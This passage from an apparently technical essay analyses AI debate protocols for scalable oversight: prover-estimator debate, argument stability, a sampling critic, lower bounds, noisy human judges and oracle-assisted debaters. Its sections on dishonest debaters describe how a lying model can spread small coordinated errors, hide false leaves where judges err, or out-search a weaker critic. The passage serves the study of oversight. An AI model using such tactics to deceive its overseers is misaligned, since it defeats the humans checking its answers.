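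Real arguments are rarely this symmetrical, so the proof needs a more general idea, indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can choose probabilities that no test Alice is able to run can distinguish, on average, from the true answers. Bob may still not know where the flaw is, but he no longer loses the debate because of it.

### Why an honest argument has to be stable

An honest Alice has a different problem, because a dishonest Bob can spread his lie over many subclaims. Suppose she claims that a statistical method is sound because most of nine studies support it, and all nine really do. Bob gives the main claim only 20%, which is 80 points too low. He then has two options:

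- He can give honest probabilities for the nine studies. The draws then always support the claim, which contradicts his 20%, and Alice gains 0.8 times the weight of that round.
- He can stay consistent by making most of the studies come out false in 80% of the draws. At least five of the nine have to be false in each of those draws, so his probability for some study must be off by at least 0.8 × 5/9, or about 44 points. Alice picks that study, and a person confirms that it supports the claim.

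Here ρ is 1.8. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability can change the main claim's probability by at most ρ times ε. The weights also use ρ. In a debate with one round of splitting, Bob loses 0.8/1.8 under either option, so he can't reduce his loss by choosing when to stop lying.

Now suppose the claim needs all nine studies. Bob can make one randomly chosen study come out false in 80% of the draws. His probability for each study is then off by less than 9 percentage points, and Alice gains less than 0.09. Li and colleagues point out that ρ is *n* for any claim that needs all *n* of its parts. If two-thirds of a large set of papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is 4, because a liar has to reverse a quarter of the supporting papers.

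Stability is therefore necessary for completeness. Without it, Bob can lie about a true claim while staying close to the truth on every subclaim, and Alice earns hardly more by being honest than by lying. Soundness doesn't need stability, because an honest Bob relies only on Alice being unable to tell his probabilities from the truth, so she gains nothing by defending a false claim with an unstable argument.

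This makes the protocol safe to use on an argument of unknown stability, but it may also be useless there. The 20,000-sentence contract, where one bad sentence decides the result, is about as unstable as an argument can be. If developers split it into sentences in a single round and set ρ to 20,000, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only one in 400 million. If they set ρ lower, she loses that guarantee.

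Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest making arguments more stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote, an idea that von Neumann used to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Scientists do something similar when they drop one study at a time from a meta-analysis to see whether the conclusion changes. But the evidence has to be independent, and the protocol can't check that. Three papers that reuse one faulty dataset look like three pieces of evidence, but they share its errors. Voting can then make a bad argument look robust, so a mistake about independence affects safety as well as usefulness.

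### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 contains both guarantees. It concerns questions that a debate can split through *d* levels, with *q* subclaims each time:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument, and each split is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance for Bob's imperfections. This Bob needs a circuit whose size is of order *q*·2^(3*q*)·*n*·*d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question.

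The completeness condition asks a lot of Alice, who has to know the answers to the subclaims as well as to the main question.

Suppose η is ε/ρ^(*d*+1). Theorem 6.2 uses the two guarantees to show that in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, and that fraction is a small multiple of ε. If she answered only 80% correctly, Bob could limit her payoff to (0.8 + ε)/ρ^(*d*+1), while honesty would earn her about 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ε at 1%, she would lose about a fifth of her payoff by lying.

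The equilibrium is Stackelberg because an honest Alice can use the same strategy against every Bob, while an honest Bob has to adapt his strategy to the Alice he faces.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the example with 100 subclaims, a dishonest Alice who always says "too low" gains a little in 99 debates out of 100 and loses a lot in the other. Someone who treated the winner of a single debate as the honest party would usually be wrong, even though lying gains her nothing on average. The protocol is therefore a way to reward models during training, and the result of a single debate is weak evidence about the question debated.

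On the other hand, if Alice's average payoff is close to the level that honesty guarantees, and Bob is playing about as well as he can, she must be answering almost every question correctly. If no stable arguments exist for the questions, her payoff falls below that level and developers can see that training hasn't worked. But a high payoff against a poorly trained Bob could just mean that he is easy to beat.

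### How much more computing power Bob needs

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that Bob can refute dishonest arguments with "comparable compute". This is reasonable in complexity theory, because 2^(3*q*) is a constant when *q* is fixed, and the compute Bob needs grows polynomially with the other quantities. The constant is exponential in *q* because Bob has to represent a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers to the *q* subclaims.

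The bound counts gates in Bob's circuit. Each gate can call Alice, so a single gate may require running an entire AI model rather than one ordinary computing step. At one second per call, 1.2 billion calls would take 38 years if they ran one after another.

The table shows values calculated from the theorem's upper bound for a debate with five levels, ρ = 2 and ε = 10%. They leave out the theorem's unstated constants and the factor *n*·*d*². Here η is 0.1/2⁶, or about 0.0016, so dividing by η² multiplies the bound by 409,600.

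| Subclaims per split (*q*) | *q*·2^(3*q*) | After dividing by η² | Leaves in the whole tree (*q*⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 52 million | 32 |
| 5 | 163,840 | 67 billion | 3,125 |
| 9 | about 1.2 billion | 495 trillion | 59,049 |

In all three cases, Bob would do better to ignore the construction and search the whole tree. The bound can help only with much deeper arguments. Each extra level multiplies the bound by ρ², which is 4 here, and the number of leaves by *q*. With nine subclaims per split, the figure in the third column is smaller than the number of leaves only once the tree has 34 levels and about 3 × 10³² leaves.

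If ρ is 4, as in the example with the two-thirds majority, each level multiplies the bound by 16. The tree then grows faster than the bound only if Alice uses at least 17 subclaims per split, and *q*·2^(3*q*) is already about 4 × 10¹⁶ at that point. Wide splits allow many pieces of evidence for a claim, but they also make this bound very large.

A real Bob may need far less computing power, since the proof doesn't try to minimize it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the minimum he needs. The theorem shows that Bob's disadvantage no longer has to grow with the full size of the argument, which was the problem with obfuscation. But it doesn't support the idea that a slightly larger model, or the same model with a little more time to think, would be enough.

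### What changed in the 2026 correction

The corrected version multiplies the bound for Bob by 2^*q*, or 512 when *q* is 9. The earlier bound was of order *q*·2^(2*q*)·*n*·*d*²/η².

The definition of stability also differs. The earlier one covered only cases in which Bob's probability for each subclaim stayed close to the truth however the previous subclaims turned out. In a vote among 99 studies that all support a claim, such small errors almost never reverse the majority, so the argument looked almost perfectly stable. But Bob can coordinate his errors. If he makes a random 50 studies come out false in 2% of the draws, his probability for each study is off by only about one point, but the majority is wrong in 2% of the draws. The new definition includes errors like these, which gives the argument a ρ of about 2.

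The example with 100 subclaims also exposes a gap in the earlier rules. Those rules carried over to the next round the probability that Bob gave a subclaim after seeing the simulated answers to previous ones. If subclaim 30 is false in the simulation, Bob gives each later subclaim 100%, because he knows that there is only one flaw. But the real flaw may be elsewhere, so Alice can pick subclaim 31 and say "too high". She gains a full point if it is false and loses nothing if it is true. She could not challenge Bob's overall probability of 99% without risking a loss.

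The earlier stability condition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. Barnes objected to this in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post because it ruled out any argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. The corrected theorem lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it no longer excludes long proofs outright. But a high ρ reduces the honest payoff and increases Bob's computing bound so quickly that few long proofs are likely to benefit.

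### A small estimator exists, but the proof can't build one

The proof constructs Bob in steps:

1. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely.
2. The procedure looks for a test, built from calls to Alice, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers.
3. If it finds one, it adjusts Bob's probabilities so that the test works less well.
4. It repeats this until no test works.

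This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard way to improve a strategy through many small corrections. A known theorem limits the number of corrections, and each adds only a small piece to Bob's circuit, so the finished circuit is small. But step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". They use it to prove that a small Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

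Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, asked on the forum whether this was because the mere existence of small circuits for Bob is "too weak to be practically relevant". Barnes replied that the main reason was instead that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments, where it was hard to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

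Barnes's objection seems right about the physics debates, where an honest expert may have only a long argument in which every step matters, but it doesn't settle Pfau's question. Training can find a small Bob only if one exists, so the theorem removes one reason to think the approach must fail. The theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to succeed, because such training learns only from the payoffs, while the proof relies on comparing Bob with the truth at every step.

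Barnes saw two other reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the 2019 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a future protocol might recognise when debaters understand a long, fragile argument well enough to quickly find the error if it were wrong, and allow the argument in those cases.

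Irving agreed and said later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

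### If Alice knows where the flaw is

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. But if Alice is "a very different model, or a stronger model", the guarantee fails, because she can use arguments Bob has no defence against.

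In the example with 100 subclaims, a stronger Alice could find the false one while Bob still gives it a 99% probability of being true. She picks it, says "too high" and gains 0.99 when a person confirms that it is false. Although her original answer was wrong, she is rewarded for exposing its flaw because Bob failed to predict it. This is why soundness allows Bob to call on Alice. Prover-estimator debate therefore protects a critic who is as ignorant as the liar, but not one who knows less.

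### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the prover and the estimator using small language models. Both started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. A stronger model stood in for human judgement. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates but the prover only after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to a nearly fixed opponent.

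Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one completed only 120 training iterations in four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

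Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory, but they argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to infer from models that couldn't split a claim coherently. The experiment also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, because it included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The estimator's lack of progress is more worrying, because its task was easier than the one the theory gives it. It learned directly from a stronger model's verdicts on subclaims, while Bob would have no one to tell him which subclaims are true when facing a truly obfuscated argument.

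## A critic who samples claims, and the limit on what any critic can do

Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are true if he can pick one at random, with the right probabilities, and make Alice defend it. Li and colleagues built a debate protocol on this idea in October 2026. Three of the four researchers had found the error in the original prover-estimator theorem. Their protocol works for the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, those with a low ρ, but it gives stronger guarantees and gives Bob much less to do.

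### A round of the debate

Alice starts by answering the main question. The debate has a fixed rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote, and a fixed limit on ρ. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one yes or no. If her answers don't combine to the answer she gave for the claim, she loses at once.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, the argument is too fragile and Alice loses at once.
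3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her and loses otherwise.

In the earlier example, the statistical method is sound if most of nine studies support it. This time Alice says that six do and three don't. If the claim is false, at most four of the studies support the method, so at least two of her six yes answers are wrong. Bob picks one of those six at random and has at least a 2 in 6 chance of picking a wrong one. Here ρ is 3, the inverse of that chance. Bob ignores the three studies that Alice says don't support the method, because an error there would only strengthen her case.

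### The linear program behind the odds

The right odds are easy to see for a majority vote. For other rules, Bob can find them by solving a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints.

Call a set of Alice's answers a block if reversing all of them would reverse the answer to the claim. There are two ways to calculate ρ:

- Give each block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0, so that for every answer, the blocks that contain it weigh at most 1 in total. The largest possible sum of all the *w*(*B*) is ρ.
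- Give each answer *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0, so that the answers in every block weigh at least 1 in total. The smallest possible sum of all the *t*(*i*) is also ρ.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes these as a packing problem and a hitting problem. They are duals of each other, so their best values are equal. Half of this is easy to check, because for any permitted weights

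Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ Σ *w*(*B*) × (total *t* in *B*) = Σ *t*(*i*) × (total *w* of the blocks containing *i*) ≤ Σ *t*(*i*).

In the nine-study example, the smallest blocks are the 15 pairs of yes answers. Each of the six yes answers belongs to five pairs, so every pair can have a weight of 1/5, for a total of 3. Giving each yes answer a weight of 1/2 gives every pair a weight of 1, and the six answer weights also add up to 3. No packing can exceed 3 and no set of answer weights can total less, so ρ is 3.

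The block weights give the best way to hide a lie. If a liar picks block *B* with probability *w*(*B*)/ρ and makes exactly the answers in it wrong, the claim is always false, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. This is why ρ equals the stability of an argument in prover-estimator debate. Bob's best way to search for the lie is to use the answer weights, drawing answer *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ.

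The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the method is sound only if its published code is correct and most of the nine studies support it. A single error about the code would overturn the claim, so that answer gets a weight of 1. The six yes answers keep a weight of 1/2, and ρ rises to 4. Bob then checks the code a quarter of the time and each of the six studies an eighth of the time. The robust programs in Chen and colleagues' single-debater protocols correspond to giving every answer the same weight.

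The quantity is older than AI debate. *Sculpting Quantum Speedups* (2015) traces it to Aaronson, who asked how many random queries it takes to tell a given input from every input that would produce a different answer. Bob has the same problem when Alice gives him a list of answers and he wants to know whether the list is right or the claim is false.

### Why a lie has at least a 1/ρ chance of surfacing

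The proof of the protocol's soundness is short:

1. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.
2. *B* contains at least one subclaim. If all her answers were correct, they would combine to the correct answer to the claim, and she would have lost for contradicting herself.
3. Reversing exactly the answers in *B* produces the correct answers and therefore reverses the result. So *B* is a block.
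4. The answers in every block weigh at least 1, and all the answers together weigh at most ρ. Bob therefore draws from *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After *d* rounds, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever her strategy. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, because everything she defends is true.

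One debate is rarely enough, so the debaters repeat it. The table gives calculated figures for four rounds where each claim splits into nine parts and most of those parts must be true.

| Parts that Alice says are true | ρ | Lowest chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1 in 10.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1 in 30 | 88 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
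| 5 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 1,871 |

Even with only six true parts in each group, people judge 242 leaves instead of the full tree's 9⁴ = 6,561. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one human answer, but the debaters would have to work through every leaf.

In a tree this small, the sampling protocol saves human time but not necessarily Alice's. She answers 36 subclaims in each debate. Over 242 debates, that comes to 8,712 answers if she starts from scratch each time, more than the 7,380 subclaims in the whole tree. The saving grows with depth. With ten rounds, the tree has about 3.5 billion leaves, while a 95% chance of catching a lie requires about 177,000 debates and, in total, about 16 million answers from Alice.

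### Fifty papers out of ninety-nine

A narrow majority makes sampling almost useless. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one wrong answer is enough to overturn the majority, so each of the 50 answers is a block by itself and ρ is 50. If she says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those answers must be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 3.9. If the same pattern holds over four rounds, a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 680 debates for the wide majority and almost 19 million for the narrow one.

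With the fragility check, Bob doesn't need those 19 million debates. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents the argument with 50 papers. The check also defeats the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, where every one of a million intervals must be free of factors, so ρ is a million. Bob can tell from the combining rule alone that this argument is too fragile, without finding a factor.

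But Alice also loses if exactly 50 papers support the claim. Li and colleagues defend this restriction as natural, arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece rests on a fuzzy human judgement. That is reasonable for a literature review but much less so for a long proof or a contract, where the protocol offers no advantage over prover-estimator debate.

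### A critic weaker than the liar

Bob needs only the combining rule, Alice's answers and a source of random numbers, and he never works out whether a subclaim is true. For a majority vote, he could be an ordinary program rather than an AI model. A complicated rule may take more work, because *q* answers have up to 2^*q* − 1 possible blocks, which is 511 for nine answers and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. Splitting a claim into many subclaims therefore requires a rule with enough symmetry for Bob to find the odds without listing every block.

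Prover-estimator debate needs a much more capable Bob than the sampling protocol does, and a stronger Alice may still beat him by locating a flaw that he can't find. In the sampling protocol, knowing where the flaw is doesn't help her, because she has to commit to her answers before Bob draws his sample. However she arranges the errors, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching her. She could avoid this only by predicting his random numbers or by finding a false leaf that the judge will accept.

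A stronger Bob can still be useful. If he knows that study 4 is the problem, he can pick it directly and perhaps win the first debate. If he knows nothing, he can count on the 1/ρ chance.

The burden falls instead on an honest Alice, because the completeness theorem requires her to find a decomposition with a low ρ and to know the correct answer at every point in it. If she gets one subclaim wrong while defending a true claim, a strong and dishonest Bob can challenge that subclaim and win. The protocol therefore protects a weak honest debater against a strong liar only when the honest debater is the critic.

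Both sides also depend on the combining rule. The proof assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the claim, and that people can easily verify this. Studies that share a faulty dataset break this assumption, as they do in prover-estimator debate. Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and still reach the wrong answer to the claim, which leaves Bob no false subclaim answer to find. The blog post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally that existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

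### A guarantee for each question

Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average. When ε is 1%, the equilibrium that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe can still leave Alice wrong on almost 5% of questions, and these could be the ones that matter most. The sampling protocol has a worst-case guarantee: every false claim has at least a certain chance of being exposed. A developer who cares about one particular claim, such as the main finding of an AI agent's research project, can therefore learn something about it by holding 242 debates on that claim.

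The same sampling routine also works against every Alice, including one trained specifically to beat it, so Bob no longer has to adapt to each new one.

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice when she can meet the completeness conditions, because honest play then wins every time. It is only approximately true for Bob, because if Alice always lied about study 3, he would do better to pick study 3 every time than to sample. But over 242 debates, sampling wins at least 95% of the time whatever Alice does, so no other strategy could improve his chances by more than five percentage points.

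A dominant strategy can still be hard to learn. Alice may lose only one debate in 81 by lying, so with one debate per question, an honest model would win 100% of the time and a dishonest one up to 98.8%. Training would have to pick up that small difference among everything else that affects the reward. Holding many debates per question makes the difference larger but training more expensive.

### The limit on any critic

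Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can only query human judgement. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker that sees the whole tree and has unlimited computing time and unlimited communication with Alice. The only limit is on the number of questions it puts to human judgement.

If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that must be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. For the nine-study tree with a 5% error rate, the minimum is 73 questions, compared with 242 debates in the sampling protocol. The protocol is therefore optimal up to a moderate factor for each argument, not just the hardest ones.

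The nine-study tree shows why. At each level, Alice needs only two wrong answers among six, so 2⁴ = 16 false leaves are enough to make the main claim false. They can be anywhere among 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves that all appear to support it. If the false leaves are spread at random in this pattern, each leaf has a 1 in 81 chance of being false, so a checker that asks *m* questions finds a false one with probability at most *m*/81. Until then, it gets the same answers it would get if the claim were true.

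More computing power doesn't change this, because the missing information is in the human answers, and even a critic ten times as fast as Alice has to ask for them.

The lower bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. It is compatible with the finding by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to read only about log *n* bits, because that finding counts only what the judge reads and leaves the search to the debaters. So the bound doesn't mean that people must personally answer 73 questions. A model that predicts people accurately could answer most of them, though the outcome would then depend on how good its predictions are.

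The proof also requires every leaf to be a different question. If all nine parts of a claim came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. Finally, the proof treats human judgement as a black box, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. In practice, someone who rejects one study because of its sampling method will probably reject another that used the same method, and a checker who knew this could skip some questions.

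Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. The lower bound allows an argument to have false leaves in the worst possible places, but a real Alice may not be able to build such an argument.

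### If the judge is wrong one time in a hundred

The theorem assumes that the judge's answer at a leaf is correct. Li and colleagues don't analyse a judge who makes mistakes, so the figures here are calculated from the protocol's rules. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently in each debate. An honest Alice then wins all 242 debates with probability 0.99²⁴², or about 9%. If a single loss is enough to reject her claim, the protocol rejects about 91% of true claims.

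To keep that figure at 5%, the judge could make at most one mistake in about 4,700 answers. Very few human judges are that reliable on questions that need judgement.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study this tradeoff for a person who checks the work of one AI model and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Their rule rejects the claim at the first failed check, and they derive how many checks keep both error rates below chosen targets. In one of their examples, a correctly executed check misses a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the person is 98.5% reliable at first and slightly less so with each round. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%.

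No review length works for the nine-study tree, because each check is so weak. Under their rule, limiting false acceptances to 5% would take 244 checks, and a true claim would pass them all only about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a longer review leaves less effort for each check. A person who judges 242 leaves in a row may not keep the error rate at 1%.

A different decision rule can fix this if the errors are independent. The table shows four options, calculated for the nine-study tree with a 1% error rate. A catch is a debate that Alice loses at the leaf.

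| When the protocol rejects Alice's claim | Debates | Human answers | Honest Alice fails | Liar passes (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one catch | 242 | 242 | 91% | 0.4% |
| After 19 catches | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4% | 5% |
| After one catch, with three judges voting on every leaf | 242 | 726 | 7% | 5% |
| After one catch that two more judges both confirm | 249 | about 252 | 0.02% | 5% |

Counting catches takes a lot of work because an honest Alice's loss rate, 1.0% of debates, is close to a liar's, which is at least 2.2%. Confirming each catch takes much less, because the extra judges review only the catches and an honest Alice faces just two or three false alarms in 249 debates.

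This is a standard problem in computer science. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) describes a model from 1994 in which every answer is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and the questioner may repeat a question. Rejecting Alice after one catch means calculating whether at least one of many noisy answers is "false". This is the OR function, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues analyse in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023). They distinguish between questions fixed in advance and questions that depend on earlier answers. Calling in more judges only after a catch is an example of the second kind.

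### Errors that all judges share

Real judges don't make independent errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that biases in human evaluators can cause systematic errors in AI oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, say that many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

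Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging over judges removes errors peculiar to one of them, but errors they all share stay in the average and produce no disagreement.

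Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from leaves that every judge misreads. Even with the confirmation rule, an honest Alice who doesn't know which leaves those are then fails about 70% of the time when Bob samples at random. A dishonest Bob who does know can lead the judge to one of them in the first debate. Having the protocol draw the subclaims would stop him from steering, but it would also stop an honest Bob from going straight to a flaw he has found.

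If Alice can predict which leaves the judge will misread, she can concede them and give the answer the judge will give. This works when eight of nine parts are true, because a concession leaves seven and a ρ of 2.3, which is within a limit of 3. When only six are true, it leaves five, and the ρ of 5 exceeds the limit. Conceding also rewards her for predicting the judge rather than for being right.

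A dishonest Alice can gain much more from the same knowledge. If she can build her argument so that all 16 false leaves are ones people misread, Bob's sampling will still reach them as often as the theorem predicts, but the judge will agree with her every time. More debates won't help, and extra computing power makes such leaves easier to find.

AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob overwrite the human answers to a small fraction ε of questions, as a partial defence. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such fraction. The list of questions Bob chooses is too long to write down, so the protocol would use a saved copy of him to determine which answers to overwrite, and would sample questions to check that the copy doesn't overwrite too many. But the copy would have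 to work out a lot in advance, and it is unclear how well the idea works when the debaters' computing power is limited.

It is also unclear which questions ε should refer to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may ask them mostly questions from that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they have to assume how often people get them wrong. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly.

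In the nine-study tree, an ε of 1% would be too high for many true claims, because it would let Bob overwrite 65 of the 6,561 leaves. If six of the nine parts are true at every level, he needs to overwrite only 16 leaves to overturn the result, whereas he would need 625 if all nine were true at every level.

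## Human debaters who play through stronger AI assistants

An honest debater in the nine-study tree has to answer 36 subclaims per debate, and the contract review takes 60,000 answers. People can't do this by hand at any useful speed, so a human debater would ask an AI system for the moves. The opponent would do the same, and each would then depend on an assistant stronger than they are. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory for this case, in which best-response oracles represent the assistants.

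### Regret

The theory measures performance by regret, which is how much better a player would have done by repeating the one statement that, in hindsight, works best across all rounds. If a debater won 55 of 100 debates but would have won 60 by using the best single argument every time, the average regret is 0.05 per debate.

In symbols, let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the player's chance of winning with statement *x* when the opponent says *y*. If the player says *x*ₜ in round *t* and the opponent says *y*ₜ, the average regret after *T* rounds is

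(1/*T*) × [max over *k* of Σ *u*(*k*, *y*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)].

Low regret means that no single statement would have done much better, even if the player doesn't win often. In a zero-sum game, low regret for both players is enough to find good play. If both have an average regret of at most ε, then each player's average strategy guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the value of the game, whatever the other does.

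The standard way to get low regret is to keep a score for every possible statement and use the high-scoring ones more often. No player can do this even for statements of 500 bits, or about 60 characters, because there are 2⁵⁰⁰ of them (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰).

### Why the best response isn't enough

A plain best-response oracle returns the best reply to the opponent's past play, but a debater who always uses its latest answer is predictable. An opponent who can work out that answer in advance can prepare something that beats it. The debater could instead choose at random, but only among statements the oracle has already returned.

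Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, worked out how much such an oracle helps. With *N* possible statements:

- A player without an oracle needs about *N* steps of computation to get low regret.
- A player with a plain oracle needs about √*N* steps. Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors.
- No algorithm with a plain oracle can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in fewer than about √*N* steps.

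For 500-bit statements, the oracle reduces the work from about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps to about 2 × 10⁷⁵, which is still far too many to carry out. Giving both players an oracle doesn't solve this, because Hazan and Koren prove that even then no algorithm can reliably get within 1/4 of the value of every game in fewer than about √*N* steps.

The second proof uses a game in which each answer from the oracle is only slightly better than the one before, so a player has to reach the best answer in small steps. In some of these games, any such search takes about √*N* steps. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a limit on regret, but the theorems are about total running time. They also concern the worst possible game, and real debates may have some structure that makes the search easier, for instance if similar statements tend to do about equally well.

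### What randomness adds

A smooth oracle adds a random number to each statement's past score before it picks the highest. An algorithm that Kalai and Vempala published in 2005 calls this oracle once per round and keeps total regret to O(√(*T* ln *N*)) over *T* rounds with *N* statements. Average regret per round is therefore O(√(ln *N*/*T*)), a bound that depends on the number of statements only through its logarithm.

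For 500-bit statements, ln *N* is about 347. If the constant is 1, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes 347/0.05², or about 139,000 rounds. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds, while doubling the length of the statements only doubles the number. The number of rounds also depends heavily on the constant. Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for internal regret, a stricter measure of whether the player would have gained by replacing one statement with another every time it came up. The constant in that proof is about 6, which would raise the 139,000 rounds to about 5 million.

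Training could plausibly run for either number of rounds, but two people arguing about one question could not. The rounds must also all be of the same game with the same payoffs, whereas debate training moves from one question to the next.

The larger problem is that the theory counts a call to the oracle as a single step. A smooth oracle needs a separate random number for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ statements and then has to find the highest total. The assistant has to do this work for the player, or find a shortcut with the same effect. So the result shows that a person who can't search may play almost optimally with the right kind of assistant, but not that such an assistant can exist.

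### A test with GPT-3.5

In December 2023 and January 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which played both debaters and the judge. They used 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of QuALITY, because the model did poorly on the harder ones. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters had the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, with at most 500 characters per turn, and the judge gave a probability for each answer after every round.

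In the control condition, the debaters always chose the most likely next word. The team then added randomness by having the debaters sample words at a temperature of 0.8, which makes less likely words more common, and by adding noise (standard deviation 0.2) to the judge's probabilities that each debater saw. With both changes, the judge picked the correct answer more often than in the control (*p* = 0.045) and gave an answer more often (*p* = 0.035).

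This is weak evidence because the *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, the team compared three variants with the control, and the first result only just reaches the usual significance threshold. Part of the gain may come from the judge committing to an answer more often. It is also unclear what the randomness was smoothing, since nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 was finding best responses. In the published transcripts, debaters repeat the same quotation round after round. On one question, about why an article lists so many prices, Debater A won both the control debate and the debate with noisy probabilities, although A had argued for opposite answers in the two.

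### Two lies and two rebuttals

In the theory, both players have equally good oracles. A small game shows what happens when one assistant is better than the other. Suppose only two lies have any chance of working, and each has one good rebuttal. Each side must choose its statement before seeing the other's. The honest debater wins 90% of debates with the right rebuttal and 40% with the wrong one.

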